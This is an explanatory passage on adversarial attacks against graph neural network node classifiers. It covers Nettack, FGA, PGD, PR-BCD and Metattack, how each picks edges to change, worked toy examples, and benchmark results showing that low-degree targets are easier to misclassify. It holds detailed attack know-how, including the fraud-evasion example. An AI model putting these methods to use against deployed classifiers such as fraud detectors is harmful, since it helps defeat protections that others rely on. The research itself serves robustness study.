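# Which nodes and edges adversarial attacks on graph node classification select, and how this compares with graph classification

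## Node classification, attacks on graphs, and what "attacked node" means

An adversarial attack on node classification is a small, deliberate change to a graph that makes a machine-learning model mislabel some of the graph's nodes. A graph is a set of nodes, with edges that join pairs of them. The models are usually graph neural networks, which compute a prediction for each node from its own data and its neighbours' data. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fraudsters who fake connections with several high-credit customers to get past a fraud detection model. Researchers often report that such attacks tend to select nodes with few edges, or nodes far from the centre of the graph. But they do not all mean the same node by "attacked node", so their results are hard to compare without knowing which node each study counted.

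Much of the evidence comes from Cora, a citation network. Its nodes are scientific papers, its edges are citation links, and each node's label is the paper's topic. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) used a version with 2,708 papers, 5,429 links and seven topics. Each paper has 1,433 features, which record the words it contains. Kipf and Welling ignored the direction of the citations and gave their model the topics of only 20 papers per class, about 5% of the total. The model had all the links and words, and had to predict the missing topics.

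Two results reported on Cora may come from somewhat different graphs, because the name covers more than one version of the dataset. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), which introduced the attack Nettack, used a version with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, while a 2026 benchmark lists 2,708 nodes and 5,069 edges.

### How a graph convolutional network labels a node

The model under attack is very often the one that Kipf and Welling proposed, the graph convolutional network or GCN. It consists of layers, and each layer mixes a node's representation with those of its neighbours. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, write the layer for a single node *u* in this form:

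$$h_u^{(k)} = \sigma\left(W^{(k)} \sum_{v \in N(u)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{|N(u)|\,|N(v)|}}\; h_v^{(k-1)}\right)$$

Here *N(u)* is the set containing *u* and its neighbours, and |*N(u)*| is its size. The term *h* with index *k* − 1 is the list of numbers that represents a node after the previous layer; before the first layer, it is the node's features. *W* is a matrix of weights learned in training, and σ is a simple non-linear function. Each layer takes the representations of the node and its neighbours, scales each one by a factor that shrinks as either node in the pair gains neighbours, adds them up, and transforms the sum. The last layer turns the result into a score for each class.

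A graph of seven papers can show the effect of a single edge. Papers A, B and C are all linked to one another, and so are E, F and G. Paper D is linked only to C and E, and is the only bridge between the two groups. A, B, C and D are about neural networks; E, F and G are about theory. Each paper has a single feature, which is +1 for neural network vocabulary and −1 for theory vocabulary. D's abstract is vague, so its feature is +0.5. The classifier is one GCN layer without *W* and σ, where a positive score means "neural networks" and a negative one means "theory".

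D's own feature has a weight of 1/3. C and E each have a weight of 1/√12, so their features of +1 and −1 cancel out. D's score is 0.167, and the model labels it correctly. An attacker then adds a link between D and G. All four weights in D's sum become 1/4, and the score becomes 0.125 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.125. The model now labels D as theory, even though the paper's text is the same.

Kipf and Welling's standard model has two layers, so a node's prediction also depends on its neighbours' neighbours. The new link between D and G would therefore alter the scores of C, E and F as well. An attacker can also change D's score without modifying D directly, for instance by linking C and G.

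### Degree, centrality and homophily

The degree of a node is the number of its edges. Closeness centrality measures how near a node is to all the others. It is the number of other nodes divided by the sum of the shortest-path lengths from the node to each of them. *Correlations among centrality measures in complex networks* bases the measure on the idea that the influence of central nodes spreads faster through a network than that of peripheral ones. In most of the work on attacks, a peripheral node is one with low closeness.

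Low degree and a peripheral position are different properties, and the seven papers show it:

| Papers | Degree | Sum of distances | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 10 | 0.60 |
| C, E | 3 | 11 | 0.55 |
| A, B, F, G | 2 | 15 | 0.40 |

No paper has a lower degree than D, yet none is more central. LibreTexts' *Network Centrality Measures* uses the same kind of node, one of degree 2 that connects two parts of a network, to show what counting edges misses. LibreTexts' *Closeness Centrality* describes the opposite case, an actor with ties to many others who have few connections to the rest of the network. Such an actor has a high degree but is central only in its own neighbourhood.

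Degree and closeness usually go together, though. *Linking the Network Centrality Measures* (2021) derives an approximate linear relation between the inverse of closeness and the logarithm of degree, and reports that it works well for several kinds of random network. A finding about low-degree nodes will therefore often hold for peripheral nodes too, and an experiment that sorts nodes by only one of the two properties cannot show which of them matters. There is some reason to suspect degree in a trained two-layer GCN, because the model's formula includes a node's number of neighbours but not its distance to distant nodes.

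Homophily is the tendency of connected nodes to share a label, and heterophily is the opposite tendency. The simplest measure in *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (2024) is edge homophily, the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class. Node homophily instead averages, over all nodes, the fraction of each node's neighbours that share its label, and adjusted homophily corrects for class sizes. In the seven-paper graph, every edge except the one between D and E is homophilic, so edge homophily is seven out of eight. The attack on D lowers it to seven out of nine. Averaging over neighbours helps a GCN when most of them share the node's topic, and an edge to the wrong class does damage because it brings that class's features into the average. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, the three commonly used citation networks, are all homophilic. Fang and colleagues analyse only homophilic graphs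 and warn that their analysis may not carry over to heterophilic ones.

### What an attacker may change

An attacker can add or remove edges, change the features of existing nodes, or add new nodes and connect them to the old ones (node injection). The budget limits how many changes the attacker may make. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) counts every added or removed edge as one change and adds the total change in feature values; its main experiments use budgets from one to five. The 2018 paper instead increased the budget with the attacked node's degree (its number of edges), on the ground that high-degree nodes are harder to fool. Success rates at a given degree are therefore not comparable between the two studies.

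The classification margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the model classifies the node correctly and negative otherwise. If the score for "theory" in the example is the negative of the score for "neural networks", the added link changes D's margin from 0.33 to −0.25. Fang and colleagues instead use the term for the probability of the correct class after the attack minus its probability before.

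Attacks also differ in when they change the graph. An evasion attack changes it after training and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A poisoning attack changes it before training, so the model learns its weights from the altered data. The two are easy to separate with images, but a model for node classification usually trains on the entire graph, including the links and features of the nodes it will later label. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* concluded that evasion is less realistic for this task, because in practice the model's owner would train it on the manipulated graph.

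A targeted attack aims to change the predictions for chosen nodes, while a global attack, which Jin and colleagues call untargeted, aims to lower accuracy over the whole graph. A targeted attack is called direct if it alters the edges or features of the chosen node itself, and an influencer attack if it alters only other nodes. An attacker who has the training data but cannot inspect the model can train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the real one, and plan the changes against that. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) still sorts attacks by the same properties: whether they happen at test time or training time, whether they target a single node or the whole graph, and whether the attacker has full knowledge of the model or sees only its predictions.

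### Three meanings of "attacked node"

The sentence "the attack targets low-degree nodes" has at least three readings. The low-degree nodes could be the target nodes, whose labels the attacker wants to change. They could be the added neighbours, which are the nodes at the other end of new edges. Or they could be nodes that the attacker edits in some other way, by changing their features or attaching injected nodes to them. The table shows each kind of change on the seven-paper graph, always with D as the target. X is a new paper that has one link and uses the vocabulary of theory.

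| Change | D's score | Node that the attacker uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | None |
| New edge between D and G | −0.125 | G, the added neighbour (degree 2 before the attack) |
| C's feature goes from +1 to −1 | −0.411 | C, whose features change (degree 3) |
| New node X, with an edge to D | −0.229 | D itself, where X attaches (degree 2 before the attack) |

In every attack, D is the only original paper that the model misclassifies. The statement "the attack hits a low-degree node" is true of every attack if "node" means the target. If it means the node that the attacker uses, the statement is false when the attacker changes C's features, because no paper has a higher degree than C. Replacing "low-degree" with "peripheral" changes the pattern again, because D is the most central paper in the graph and G is among the least central.

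When Ngo and colleagues write that low-degree nodes are more vulnerable, they mean target nodes. They pick a set of nodes that the model labels correctly, attack each in turn, and count how many labels change. This count does not show which nodes the attack linked the targets to.

Fang and colleagues, by contrast, make both claims and distinguish between them. In one proposition, they prove for a single-layer GCN that targets of lower degree are easier to attack and that an added neighbour of lower degree has more influence on the target's representation. The proof assumes that every added edge carries the same amount of misleading information. They then drop this assumption, because a real attacker chooses among neighbours that differ in topic as well as degree. A low-degree paper from D's own field would be a poor choice for an attack on D, whatever its weight in the sum.

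Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Fang and colleagues call the added neighbour the "adversarial node", and other papers call it an attacker node. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* defines an "attacker" as any node that the adversary can manipulate. By that definition, the target in a direct attack is its own attacker node, and G in the example is neither target nor attacker. For the influencer attacks, the same paper drew five attacker nodes at random from the target's neighbourhood, so their degrees reflect the random draw and not how the attack selects nodes.

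Changes to features separate the edited node from the misclassified one most clearly. When C's feature switches from +1 to −1, C keeps its correct label, with a score of 0.472, because of A, B and D. D, which nobody edited, is misclassified. *GAIM* (2024) presents an attack of this type. It changes some features of a limited number of nodes and measures the damage by how many nodes anywhere in the graph change prediction. The edited nodes all have low degree, but only because the set-up excludes every node above a fixed degree to keep the attack away from prominent nodes. Their low degree is therefore not evidence about which nodes attacks tend to select. *GAIM* also uses "target" for the nodes it edits, whereas most work on targeted attacks uses it for the nodes the attack aims to have misclassified.

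*Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) also treats the choice of nodes to edit as a separate problem. The attacker can access only part of the network and alter only a few nodes there. It ranks the candidates by a score similar to PageRank, which rates a node by how often a random walk along the edges arrives at it. This is a ranking of nodes to edit, and the nodes misclassified as a result may be different ones.

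An injected node needs separate treatment because its degree depends on how many edges the attacker gives it. X has degree 1 because the attacker gave it one edge. The degree of the node it joins is more informative, but that node need not be the target. In a two-layer GCN, for example, an attacker could attach X to C and still affect D.

A study needs a baseline whichever node it counts as attacked. The average degree in Kipf and Welling's version of Cora is about four, and *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) shows that most nodes in Cora and Citeseer have low degree. An attack that chose nodes at random would therefore choose mostly low-degree ones, so there is a preference for them only if they make up a larger share of the selected nodes than of the nodes the attacker could have selected. The same paper finds that models classify low-degree nodes less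 accurately than high-degree ones, because low-degree nodes have few neighbours to provide information. Models may therefore misclassify some of these nodes even without an attack, which is a good reason to start from nodes that the model classifies correctly, as Ngo and colleagues do.

### Graph classification

In graph classification, the data are many separate graphs, and the model predicts one label for each graph. In the standard example, each graph is a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and the label might be whether the substance is toxic. The model computes node representations much as in node classification, and then a readout step combines them into a single representation of the graph. The attacker can make the same kinds of change, but there is no target node because the model doesn't predict labels for individual nodes. A preference for low-degree nodes can therefore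 only concern which nodes the attacker edits or connects.

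## How the main attacks choose edges

The main attacks on node classification all estimate how much damage each permitted change would do, then apply the most damaging ones. They differ in how they estimate damage and in which changes they permit, and both differences can affect which nodes appear in the results. The attacks date from 2018 to 2021, but researchers still use them. For example, *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) uses two of them, Nettack and Metattack.

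### Nettack

Nettack chooses its changes using a surrogate model, a two-layer GCN without the non-linear function σ. Without σ, the weight matrices of the two layers merge into one matrix *W*, and the model's scores for all nodes are *Â*²*XW*. Here *X* holds the node features, and *Â* holds the averaging weights from the GCN formula, with 0 for any two nodes that share no edge. *Â* is squared because each layer averages once.

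For a target node *t* with class *y*, Nettack gives each candidate edge *e* the score

$$s(e) = \max_{c \neq y}\,[\hat{A}_e^2 X W]_{t,c} - [\hat{A}_e^2 X W]_{t,y}$$

where *Â* with index *e* is the matrix after the attack adds *e*, or deletes it if the edge already exists. The score is the classification margin with its sign reversed, so a positive value means that the surrogate misclassifies the target.

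Nettack searches greedily. In each round, it discards the changes that its constraints forbid, scores the rest, and applies the one with the highest score, then repeats this on the modified graph until it uses up the budget. It can also change features, in which case it applies whichever edge or feature change scores higher. Scoring every edge from scratch would be slow, but a two-layer model's prediction for the target depends only on nodes within two steps of it. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* derives a formula that updates each relevant entry of *Â*² in constant time, so Nettack can compute the exact effect of a change on the surrogate.

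The seven-paper graph, in which D links C and E, is small enough to work through one round by hand. With *W* left out and two rounds of averaging, D's score is 0.139, so the model still labels D correctly as "neural networks". The attacker considers three changes:

| Change | D's score afterwards | Nettack's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.139 | −0.278 |
| Delete C–D | −0.282 | 0.564 |
| Add D–G | −0.125 | 0.250 |
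| Add C–G | 0.020 | −0.040 |

Deleting C–D leaves D with a single neighbour, E. After the first round of averaging, D is 0.5/2 − 1/√8 = −0.104 and E is −0.651. The second round gives D a score of −0.104/2 − 0.651/√8 = −0.282. As in the earlier examples, the score for "theory" is the negative of the score for "neural networks", so Nettack's score is −2 times D's, or 0.564. Nettack would delete C–D and then score all the candidates again on the new graph.

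The choice depends on the kind of attack. A direct attack on D can use C–D or D–G, which both include D. An influencer attack cannot change D's own edges, so of the three changes it can use only C–G, which lowers D's score but does not change the label. The 2018 experiments on Cora show a similar gap. A GCN classified 90% of the targets correctly without an attack, 67% when trained on a graph modified by influencer attacks, and 1% when trained on one modified by direct attacks.

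Nettack trains its surrogate once, on the original graph, and keeps *W* fixed while it searches. In a poisoning attack, the real model then trains on the modified graph, but the scores don't reflect that training. Jin and colleagues classify such attacks as gray-box because the attacker has the training labels but not the model.

### The test on the degree distribution

A small budget may not be enough to hide an attack. Nettack therefore has an unnoticeability constraint, which requires the degrees in the modified graph to look like a sample from the same distribution as the original degrees. In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree *d* falls roughly as *d* to the power −α. Nettack estimates α from the *n* nodes whose degree is at least some minimum:

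$$\alpha \approx 1 + n\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{d_i}{d_{\min} - \frac{1}{2}}\right]^{-1}$$

Nettack estimates the power-law exponent α for the original graph, for the modified graph and for both sets of degrees combined. A likelihood ratio test then compares how well two separate values of α fit the data with how well one shared value does. Nettack accepts a change only if the test statistic stays below about 0.004, a threshold so strict that two samples from the same power law would fail 95% of the time. The test always compares the modified graph with the original, not with the graph from the previous round, so small shifts cannot add up to a large one without failing the test.

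The estimate depends on the sum of the logarithms of the degrees, so among the nodes that the test counts, a new edge shifts the estimate more at a low-degree node. An extra edge raises the sum by log(3/2), or 0.41, at a node of degree 2, but only by 0.01 at a node of degree 100. If Nettack still links its targets to low-degree nodes, this part of the constraint is unlikely to be the cause. The test excludes nodes that stay below the minimum degree, so the attacker can add edges between them without affecting it.

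*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* compared Nettack with a version without these constraints. The constrained attack still succeeded. Without the constraints, the degree distribution moved further from the original as the number of changes grew, so the degree-distribution test excludes some edges that the attack would otherwise use.

### FGA: gradients instead of exact scores

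The fast gradient attack (FGA) estimates how much each edge change would worsen the prediction without trying each one. In *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) train an ordinary two-layer GCN and define a loss for the target node that grows as its prediction gets worse. The adjacency matrix has a 1 for each pair of linked nodes and a 0 for every other pair, but they treat its entries as if they could take any value. This lets them compute the gradient, the rate at which the loss would rise if an entry increased slightly.

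A positive gradient for a pair of nodes means that adding an edge between them should increase the loss, and a negative gradient means that deleting the edge should. FGA picks the pair with the largest absolute gradient, skipping pairs where the change is impossible (such as adding an edge that already exists). It then adds or deletes the edge and recomputes the gradients.

The gradient describes a tiny change, but the attack must add or delete an entire edge. On the seven-paper graph, the two can differ enough to reverse the choice. The table uses the same two-layer linear model as before. Its last column gives the change in D's score that the gradient would predict for a whole edge:

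| Change | Actual change in D's score | Change predicted from the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Delete C–D | −0.421 | −0.262 |
| Add D–G | −0.264 | −0.480 |
| Add C–G | −0.119 | −0.161 |

A gradient attack would add D–G, although deleting C–D does more damage. This happens because a GCN scales each node's sum by degree. As the weight of D–G rises from 0 to 1, D's degree also rises and shrinks every term in D's sum, so each further increase in weight has less effect. The gradient is taken at weight 0 for a missing edge, where a small change has more effect, and at weight 1 for an existing edge, where it has less. It therefore overestimates the effect of both additions in the example and underestimates that of the deletion. The same scaling applies in larger graphs, so gradient attacks may favour additions there too, though one small example can't show by how much.

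Researchers disagree about how much such errors matter. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* plotted gradients against actual changes in loss and found that they often differed, sometimes in sign. Its gradient baseline was also weaker than Nettack, especially on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs, where a GCN still classified 41% of the targets correctly after the gradient attack, compared with 6% after Nettack. Chen and colleagues, however, report that FGA beats Nettack. With up to 20 changed edges per target, direct FGA succeeded on 86% of the PolBlogs targets and Nettack on 83%. On Cora, the figures were 100% and 93%.

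The two comparisons do not isolate the effect of using gradients. Nettack filters its candidates with a test on the degree distribution, and FGA does not. FGA also computes its gradients on a GCN that keeps its non-linear function, whereas Nettack scores edges on a linear surrogate. Either difference could help FGA even if its estimates for individual edges are less accurate.

### PGD and PR-BCD

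A greedy attack commits to one edge at a time and may miss edges that only work well together. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, instead search over all changes at once with projected gradient descent, or PGD. They give every pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the attack changes the pair, by adding or deleting an edge, and 0 means that it leaves the pair alone. If *s* is the list of these numbers, each iteration computes

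$$s^{(k)} = \Pi\left[s^{(k-1)} - \eta_k \nabla f(s^{(k-1)})\right]$$

The function *f* is an attack loss summed over the nodes, and it is lower when the model makes more or worse mistakes. The step size is η. The projection Π restores the limits by subtracting the same amount from every number and cutting the results off at 0 and 1, so that their sum does not exceed the budget.

Suppose the budget is one edge, and after a gradient step the numbers are 0.9 for adding D–G, 0.5 for deleting C–D and 0.1 for adding C–G. They add up to 1.5, which is over the budget, so the projection subtracts 0.2 from each and raises the negative result to 0. This leaves 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

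After the last iteration, the attack turns the fractions into whole edges by treating them as probabilities. It draws several random sets of changes and keeps the set that does the most damage within the budget. If the numbers above were the final ones, each draw would have a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 probability of containing only the deletion. Xu and colleagues make 20 draws, so that set would appear at least once about 85% of the time, and the attack would select it because it compares the draws by their actual loss. Random sampling can therefore correct the result when the gradient ranks changes wrongly, provided that the better change still has some probability.

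Xu and colleagues compared PGD with a greedy gradient attack on the same GCN with fixed weights. Each attack could change a number of edges equal to at most 5% of the original graph's edge count. On Cora, the GCN misclassified 18.2% of the test nodes without an attack, 25.2% after the greedy attack and 28.0% after PGD. The model and budget were the same, so the extra damage came from PGD's search method, which shows that a greedy attack does not necessarily select the most damaging set of edges.

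PGD stores one number for every pair of nodes, which is about 194 million numbers for Pubmed's 19,717 nodes. PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent) uses less memory by working with a random block of pairs at a time. It computes gradients only for that block, applies a similar projection, keeps the pairs that have gained weight, and replaces others with new random ones. It can therefore attack much larger graphs, but it cannot select an edge that never enters a block, however damaging that edge would be.

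### Metattack: gradients through training

Metattack is a global poisoning attack. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) treat the graph as a training setting and ask how changing it slightly would affect the final loss.

The surrogate is again a linear two-layer GCN. It starts from random weights θ and trains for *T* steps of gradient descent, each of which uses the adjacency matrix *A*:

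$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \lambda \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_k, A)$$

An edge therefore affects the final predictions in two ways: through the averaging in the trained model, and through the weights that the model learned. Metattack traces both effects back through all the training steps. The result is the meta-gradient, from which it computes a score for each pair of nodes:

$$S(u,v) = \frac{\partial L(\theta_T, A)}{\partial a_{uv}}\,(1 - 2a_{uv})$$

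Here *L* is the loss the attacker wants to increase, and the entry *a* is 1 if the edge exists and 0 otherwise. The factor in brackets reverses the sign for existing edges, since the attacker can delete them but not add them. Metattack applies the permitted change with the highest score, retrains the surrogate and repeats.

The attacker cannot measure *L* directly because it does not know the test nodes' labels. The strongest version of Metattack instead uses the labels the surrogate predicts on the original graph. Another version maximises the loss on the labelled training nodes.

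An attack does much more damage when it accounts for how changes to the graph affect the trained weights. In Zügner and Günnemann's experiments on Cora, such an attack raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5% by changing 5% of the edges. A simpler attack that ignored this effect raised it only to 17.2%, less than the 18.0% reached by a baseline that randomly deleted edges within classes and added edges between them.

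Another experiment applied weights trained on the original graph to a graph in which Metattack had changed 25% of the edges, and accuracy fell only from 85% to 83%. The attack thus works mainly by causing the model to learn bad weights. Xu and colleagues found that, against a GCN with fixed weights, Metattack's edges caused less misclassification (22.7%) than those of the greedy attack without retraining (25.2%). The best edge for attacking a trained model may not be the best for poisoning its training, so the two kinds of attack may select different kinds of nodes.

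### What the rules permit

Before attributing a preference to an attack, we need to know which changes it could have made. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) has the narrowest rule among these attacks. In its node classification experiments, the attacker may only delete a single edge within two steps of the target. In the seven-paper graph, the attacker could delete C–D but not add D–G. The paper's general rule for small modifications is looser. It limits the number of changed edges and requires them to stay within a neighbourhood, because in a friendship network, for instance, a new link between two people with no common friend would look suspicious.

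| Attack | Permitted edge changes | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack, direct | Add or delete edges at the target | Degree test; budget of the target's degree plus two in the main experiments |
| Nettack, influencer | Add or delete edges at chosen attacker nodes | Same as for the direct attack |
| FGA, direct | Add or delete edges at the target | Up to 20 changes |
| FGA, unlimited | Add or delete edges between any two nodes | Up to 20 changes |
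| Dai and colleagues, node-level | Delete one edge within two steps of the target | None |
| PGD, global | Add or delete edges between any two nodes | 5% of the number of edges |
| Metattack | Add or delete edges between any two nodes | Degree test; no node may lose its last edge; 5% of the number of edges in the main comparison |

In a direct attack, every changed edge has the target at one end, so half of all the edge ends are nodes that the researchers chose. The 2018 Nettack experiments used 40 correctly classified targets for each split of the data: the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and 20 random ones. If a study pools the degrees of both ends of each edge, its result partly reflects how the targets were chosen, because only the other end can show which neighbours the attack prefers.

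Limiting the attacker to the target's own edges may not weaken the attack much. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Cora, direct FGA needed an average of 3.2 changes per target, and the unlimited version needed 2.5. When they excluded the target's own edges, the average rose to 6.8.

Additions and deletions also need different baselines. In the version of Cora with 2,810 nodes, a target of degree 4 has four edges to delete and 2,805 possible edges to add, so an attack that chose among these at random would almost always add an edge. A random addition is equally likely to pick any node not yet linked to the target. The natural baseline for the degrees of added neighbours is therefore the degree distribution of those nodes, most of which have low degree.

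When an attack can delete any edge in the graph, each node appears in as many candidate deletions as it has edges. Random deletions therefore involve high-degree nodes more often than a random choice of nodes would. Metattack's rule against isolated nodes strengthens this effect by ruling out every deletion at a node of degree 1. An attack that may only delete edges could thus appear to prefer high-degree nodes even if its scores don't favor them.

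### Where a pattern can come from

A pattern in the selected edges can come from a weakness in the model, the search method or the constraints. In the seven-paper example, exact scoring selects the deletion of C–D, and C is one of the two papers with the highest degree. Gradient scoring instead ranks adding an edge to G highest, and G is a peripheral paper with low degree. The graph, model and target are the same, so the difference comes from the search. An attacker who may only add edges would choose G even with exact scores.

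An experiment can separate these influences by varying one and keeping the others fixed, as the comparison of PGD with the greedy attack does for the search. But that comparison reports error rates, from which we can't tell whether the two attacks selected nodes of different degree. Dai and colleagues tried every permitted deletion. On Cora, the best deletion for each target lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 70.7%, and their gradient method, which works much like FGA, lowered it to 71.3%. The gradient method was therefore nearly as effective as an exhaustive search, but it may not have picked the same edges, because several deletions may flip the same label and the choice among them can depend on the method.

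Zügner and Günnemann found that the degree test hardly reduced Metattack's damage, and they recommend that attackers always apply it. But a constraint that barely changes the damage can still change what the attack selects. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, for example, constrained and unconstrained feature attacks both succeeded but mostly changed different words.

The edges Nettack selects also harm a model that works differently from its surrogate, which is some evidence that they exploit more than a quirk of the surrogate. The Nettack experiments on Cora also tested DeepWalk, which learns node representations from random walks and uses neither node features nor a GCN's averaging. The share of targets it classified correctly fell from 82% to 2%. DeepWalk does not use the GCN's degree-based weights, so those weights cannot directly explain why the edges harm it.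 They may still explain why Nettack selected those edges, because it scored them on a surrogate that does use the weights.

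## Which target nodes are easiest to misclassify

Experiments from 2018 to 2026 consistently show that attacks change the labels of low-degree target nodes more often than those of high-degree ones. The size of the gap depends heavily on how many edges the attacker may change. High-degree nodes mostly keep their labels when that limit is small, but attacks can succeed against many of them if it grows with the target's degree. These experiments sort targets by degree, not closeness centrality, so they don't show whether peripheral nodes are easier to misclassify.

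### Results from 2018 and 2019

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* gave an early breakdown by degree. Nettack could make as many changes as the target had edges, plus two, and the model then trained on the modified graph. The table shows the share of targets that the model classified correctly:

| Target's degree | Without an attack | After Nettack |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 87.8% | 0.3% |
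| 6–10 | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| 11–20 | 100% | 1.4% |
| 21–100 | 100% | 3.6% |
| Over 100 | 100% | 5.0% |

High-degree targets kept their correct labels slightly more often, but the attack left almost no target correctly classified, so the groups could differ by little. The order reverses when vulnerability is measured by the drop in accuracy, which was 95 points for targets with more than 100 edges and 87.5 points for those with one to five. The drop was smaller for low-degree targets because the model already mislabelled 12% of them before the attack.

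Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, attacked every node in Cora in turn. A logistic regression classifier predicted each paper's topic from its DeepWalk representation. The attacker could change only the target's own edges, with a budget of the target's degree plus three. The attack estimated the classification margin that each possible change would produce and applied the changes with the smallest margins. DeepWalk then learned new representations from the modified graph.

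On average, the classifier mislabelled 77.89% of the nodes after this attack and 33.64% after the same number of random changes. Both figures presumably include some nodes that it mislabelled before any changes, since Bojchevski and Günnemann did not restrict the targets to correctly classified nodes. Low-degree nodes were easier to misclassify. The attack succeeded against some high-degree nodes, but random changes never did. DeepWalk does not use a GCN's averaging weights, so those weights cannot be the only reason low-degree targets are easier to misclassify.

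Bojchevski and Günnemann did not find the same pattern in the edges selected by their global attack, which aims to damage the representations of all nodes. They grouped the attack's top 1,000 edges on Cora by the degrees of both endpoints and compared the size of each group with the number of such edges in the graph. They found endpoints of low, medium and high degree, and concluded that degree alone does not distinguish adversarial edges from others. A global attack therefore does not necessarily change edges at the nodes that are easiest to misclassify.

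### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with more than 453,000 training runs. They tested seven attacks on six datasets. The attacks were Nettack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA, GOttack and L1D-RND. SGA saves time by searching only a small part of the graph around the target. GOttack narrows Nettack's search to nodes with certain structural roles. L1D-RND is their own simple baseline, which adds or removes edges at random, with some preference based on degree and features.

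The attacked models include four without any defence: the GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA, which differ in how they combine the representations of a node's neighbours. Another nine have defences. For most datasets, Ngo and colleagues drew five random splits, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for choosing the model's settings and 80% for testing. They trained the chosen model three times on each split and picked 50 test nodes that it classified correctly:

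- the ten with the highest degree
- the ten with the lowest degree
- the ten with the largest margin
- the ten with the smallest margin
- ten at random

Each attack started from the original graph. Five splits, three runs and 50 targets give 750 attempts for each combination of attack, model, dataset and budget. Of these, 150 are against the highest-degree nodes.

In poisoning attacks on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, low-degree and low-margin targets were much easier to misclassify than high-degree targets. The high-degree targets had misclassification rates of only 0.05 to 0.28, averaged over the four undefended models.

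A finer breakdown covers evasion attacks on Cora and Citeseer. It averages the results of Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD over the same four models:

| Target's degree | Misclassification rate on Cora | Misclassification rate on Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 11 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 13 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

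The rate falls steeply up to about degree 9 and unevenly after that. On Cora, it is 0.47 at degree 12 but 0.06 at degree 14. The standard deviations at degrees 11 to 13 are between 0.41 and 0.47, as large as the rates, so the rises there may well be noise. Ngo and colleagues instead suggest that local structure and model biases interact with degree. They do not give the attack budget for this breakdown, and the slope could differ between one changed edge and five.

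The gap also appeared when the attacks changed features instead of edges. They succeeded on 94.85% of low-degree targets and 11.92% of high-degree ones.

There is much less evidence from large graphs. The largest dataset, OGB-arXiv, is a citation network of about 169,000 computer science papers. Only SGA, PR-BCD and L1D-RND finished on it within the 120-hour limit, and only against the GCN and GraphSAGE. SGA, the strongest of the three, changed the GCN's label for 36.7% of the targets with one edge and 58.7% with five in the evasion setting. Ngo and colleagues do not break these results down by node degree.

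### How the choice of targets changes the average

Many studies choose 40 targets the way the Nettack evaluation did, half by margin and half at random. According to Ngo and colleagues, the evaluations of PR-BCD and GOttack follow this rule, while those of FGA and SGA used random targets. Most nodes in a citation network have low degree, so a random draw rarely includes any of the few with very high degree. Choosing by margin does not guarantee including them either.

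Suppose an attack misclassifies 60% of ordinary targets and 10% of the highest-degree ones. A study that uses 40 ordinary targets would report a 60% success rate. Adding ten of the highest-degree nodes would lower the rate for the same attack to (40 × 60% + 10 × 10%) / 50 = 50%.

Ngo and colleagues found that including degree as a criterion for choosing targets lowered misclassification rates by an average of 9.8 percentage points (6.9 on Cora, 7.5 on Citeseer and 15.0 on Pubmed). The largest drop was 26.9 points, for PGD against a GCN on Pubmed with a budget of three. For comparison, choosing the attacked model's settings on validation data instead of using fixed ones changed the rates by an average of 5.2 points, in either direction.

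The new targets lowered the scores of most attacks but rarely changed how the attacks ranked by much. For a given model, no attack's average rank moved by more than 1.7 places. The usual 40 targets are therefore less reliable for judging how vulnerable a model is than for judging which attack is best.

Ngo and colleagues conclude that evaluations which ignore degree systematically overstate both the strength of attacks and the fragility of the models. This is right for high-degree nodes, such as the most connected accounts in a social network. But their own average doesn't describe a typical node either, because the ten highest-degree nodes make up 0.4% of Cora's nodes and 20% of their targets. A random sample gives a better estimate for a typical node, and separate rates for each degree are more informative than any single average.

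### Fixed budgets and budgets that grow with degree

A budget of five edges means something very different for a node with two edges and a node with 100. At the first, the attacker can delete both existing edges and still add three to nodes of another class. At the second, at least 95 of the original neighbours remain. The table shows how many changes each budget allows per existing edge of the target:

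| Target's degree | Fixed budget of 5 | Degree plus 2 (Nettack) | Degree plus 3 (Bojchevski and Günnemann) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| 15 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

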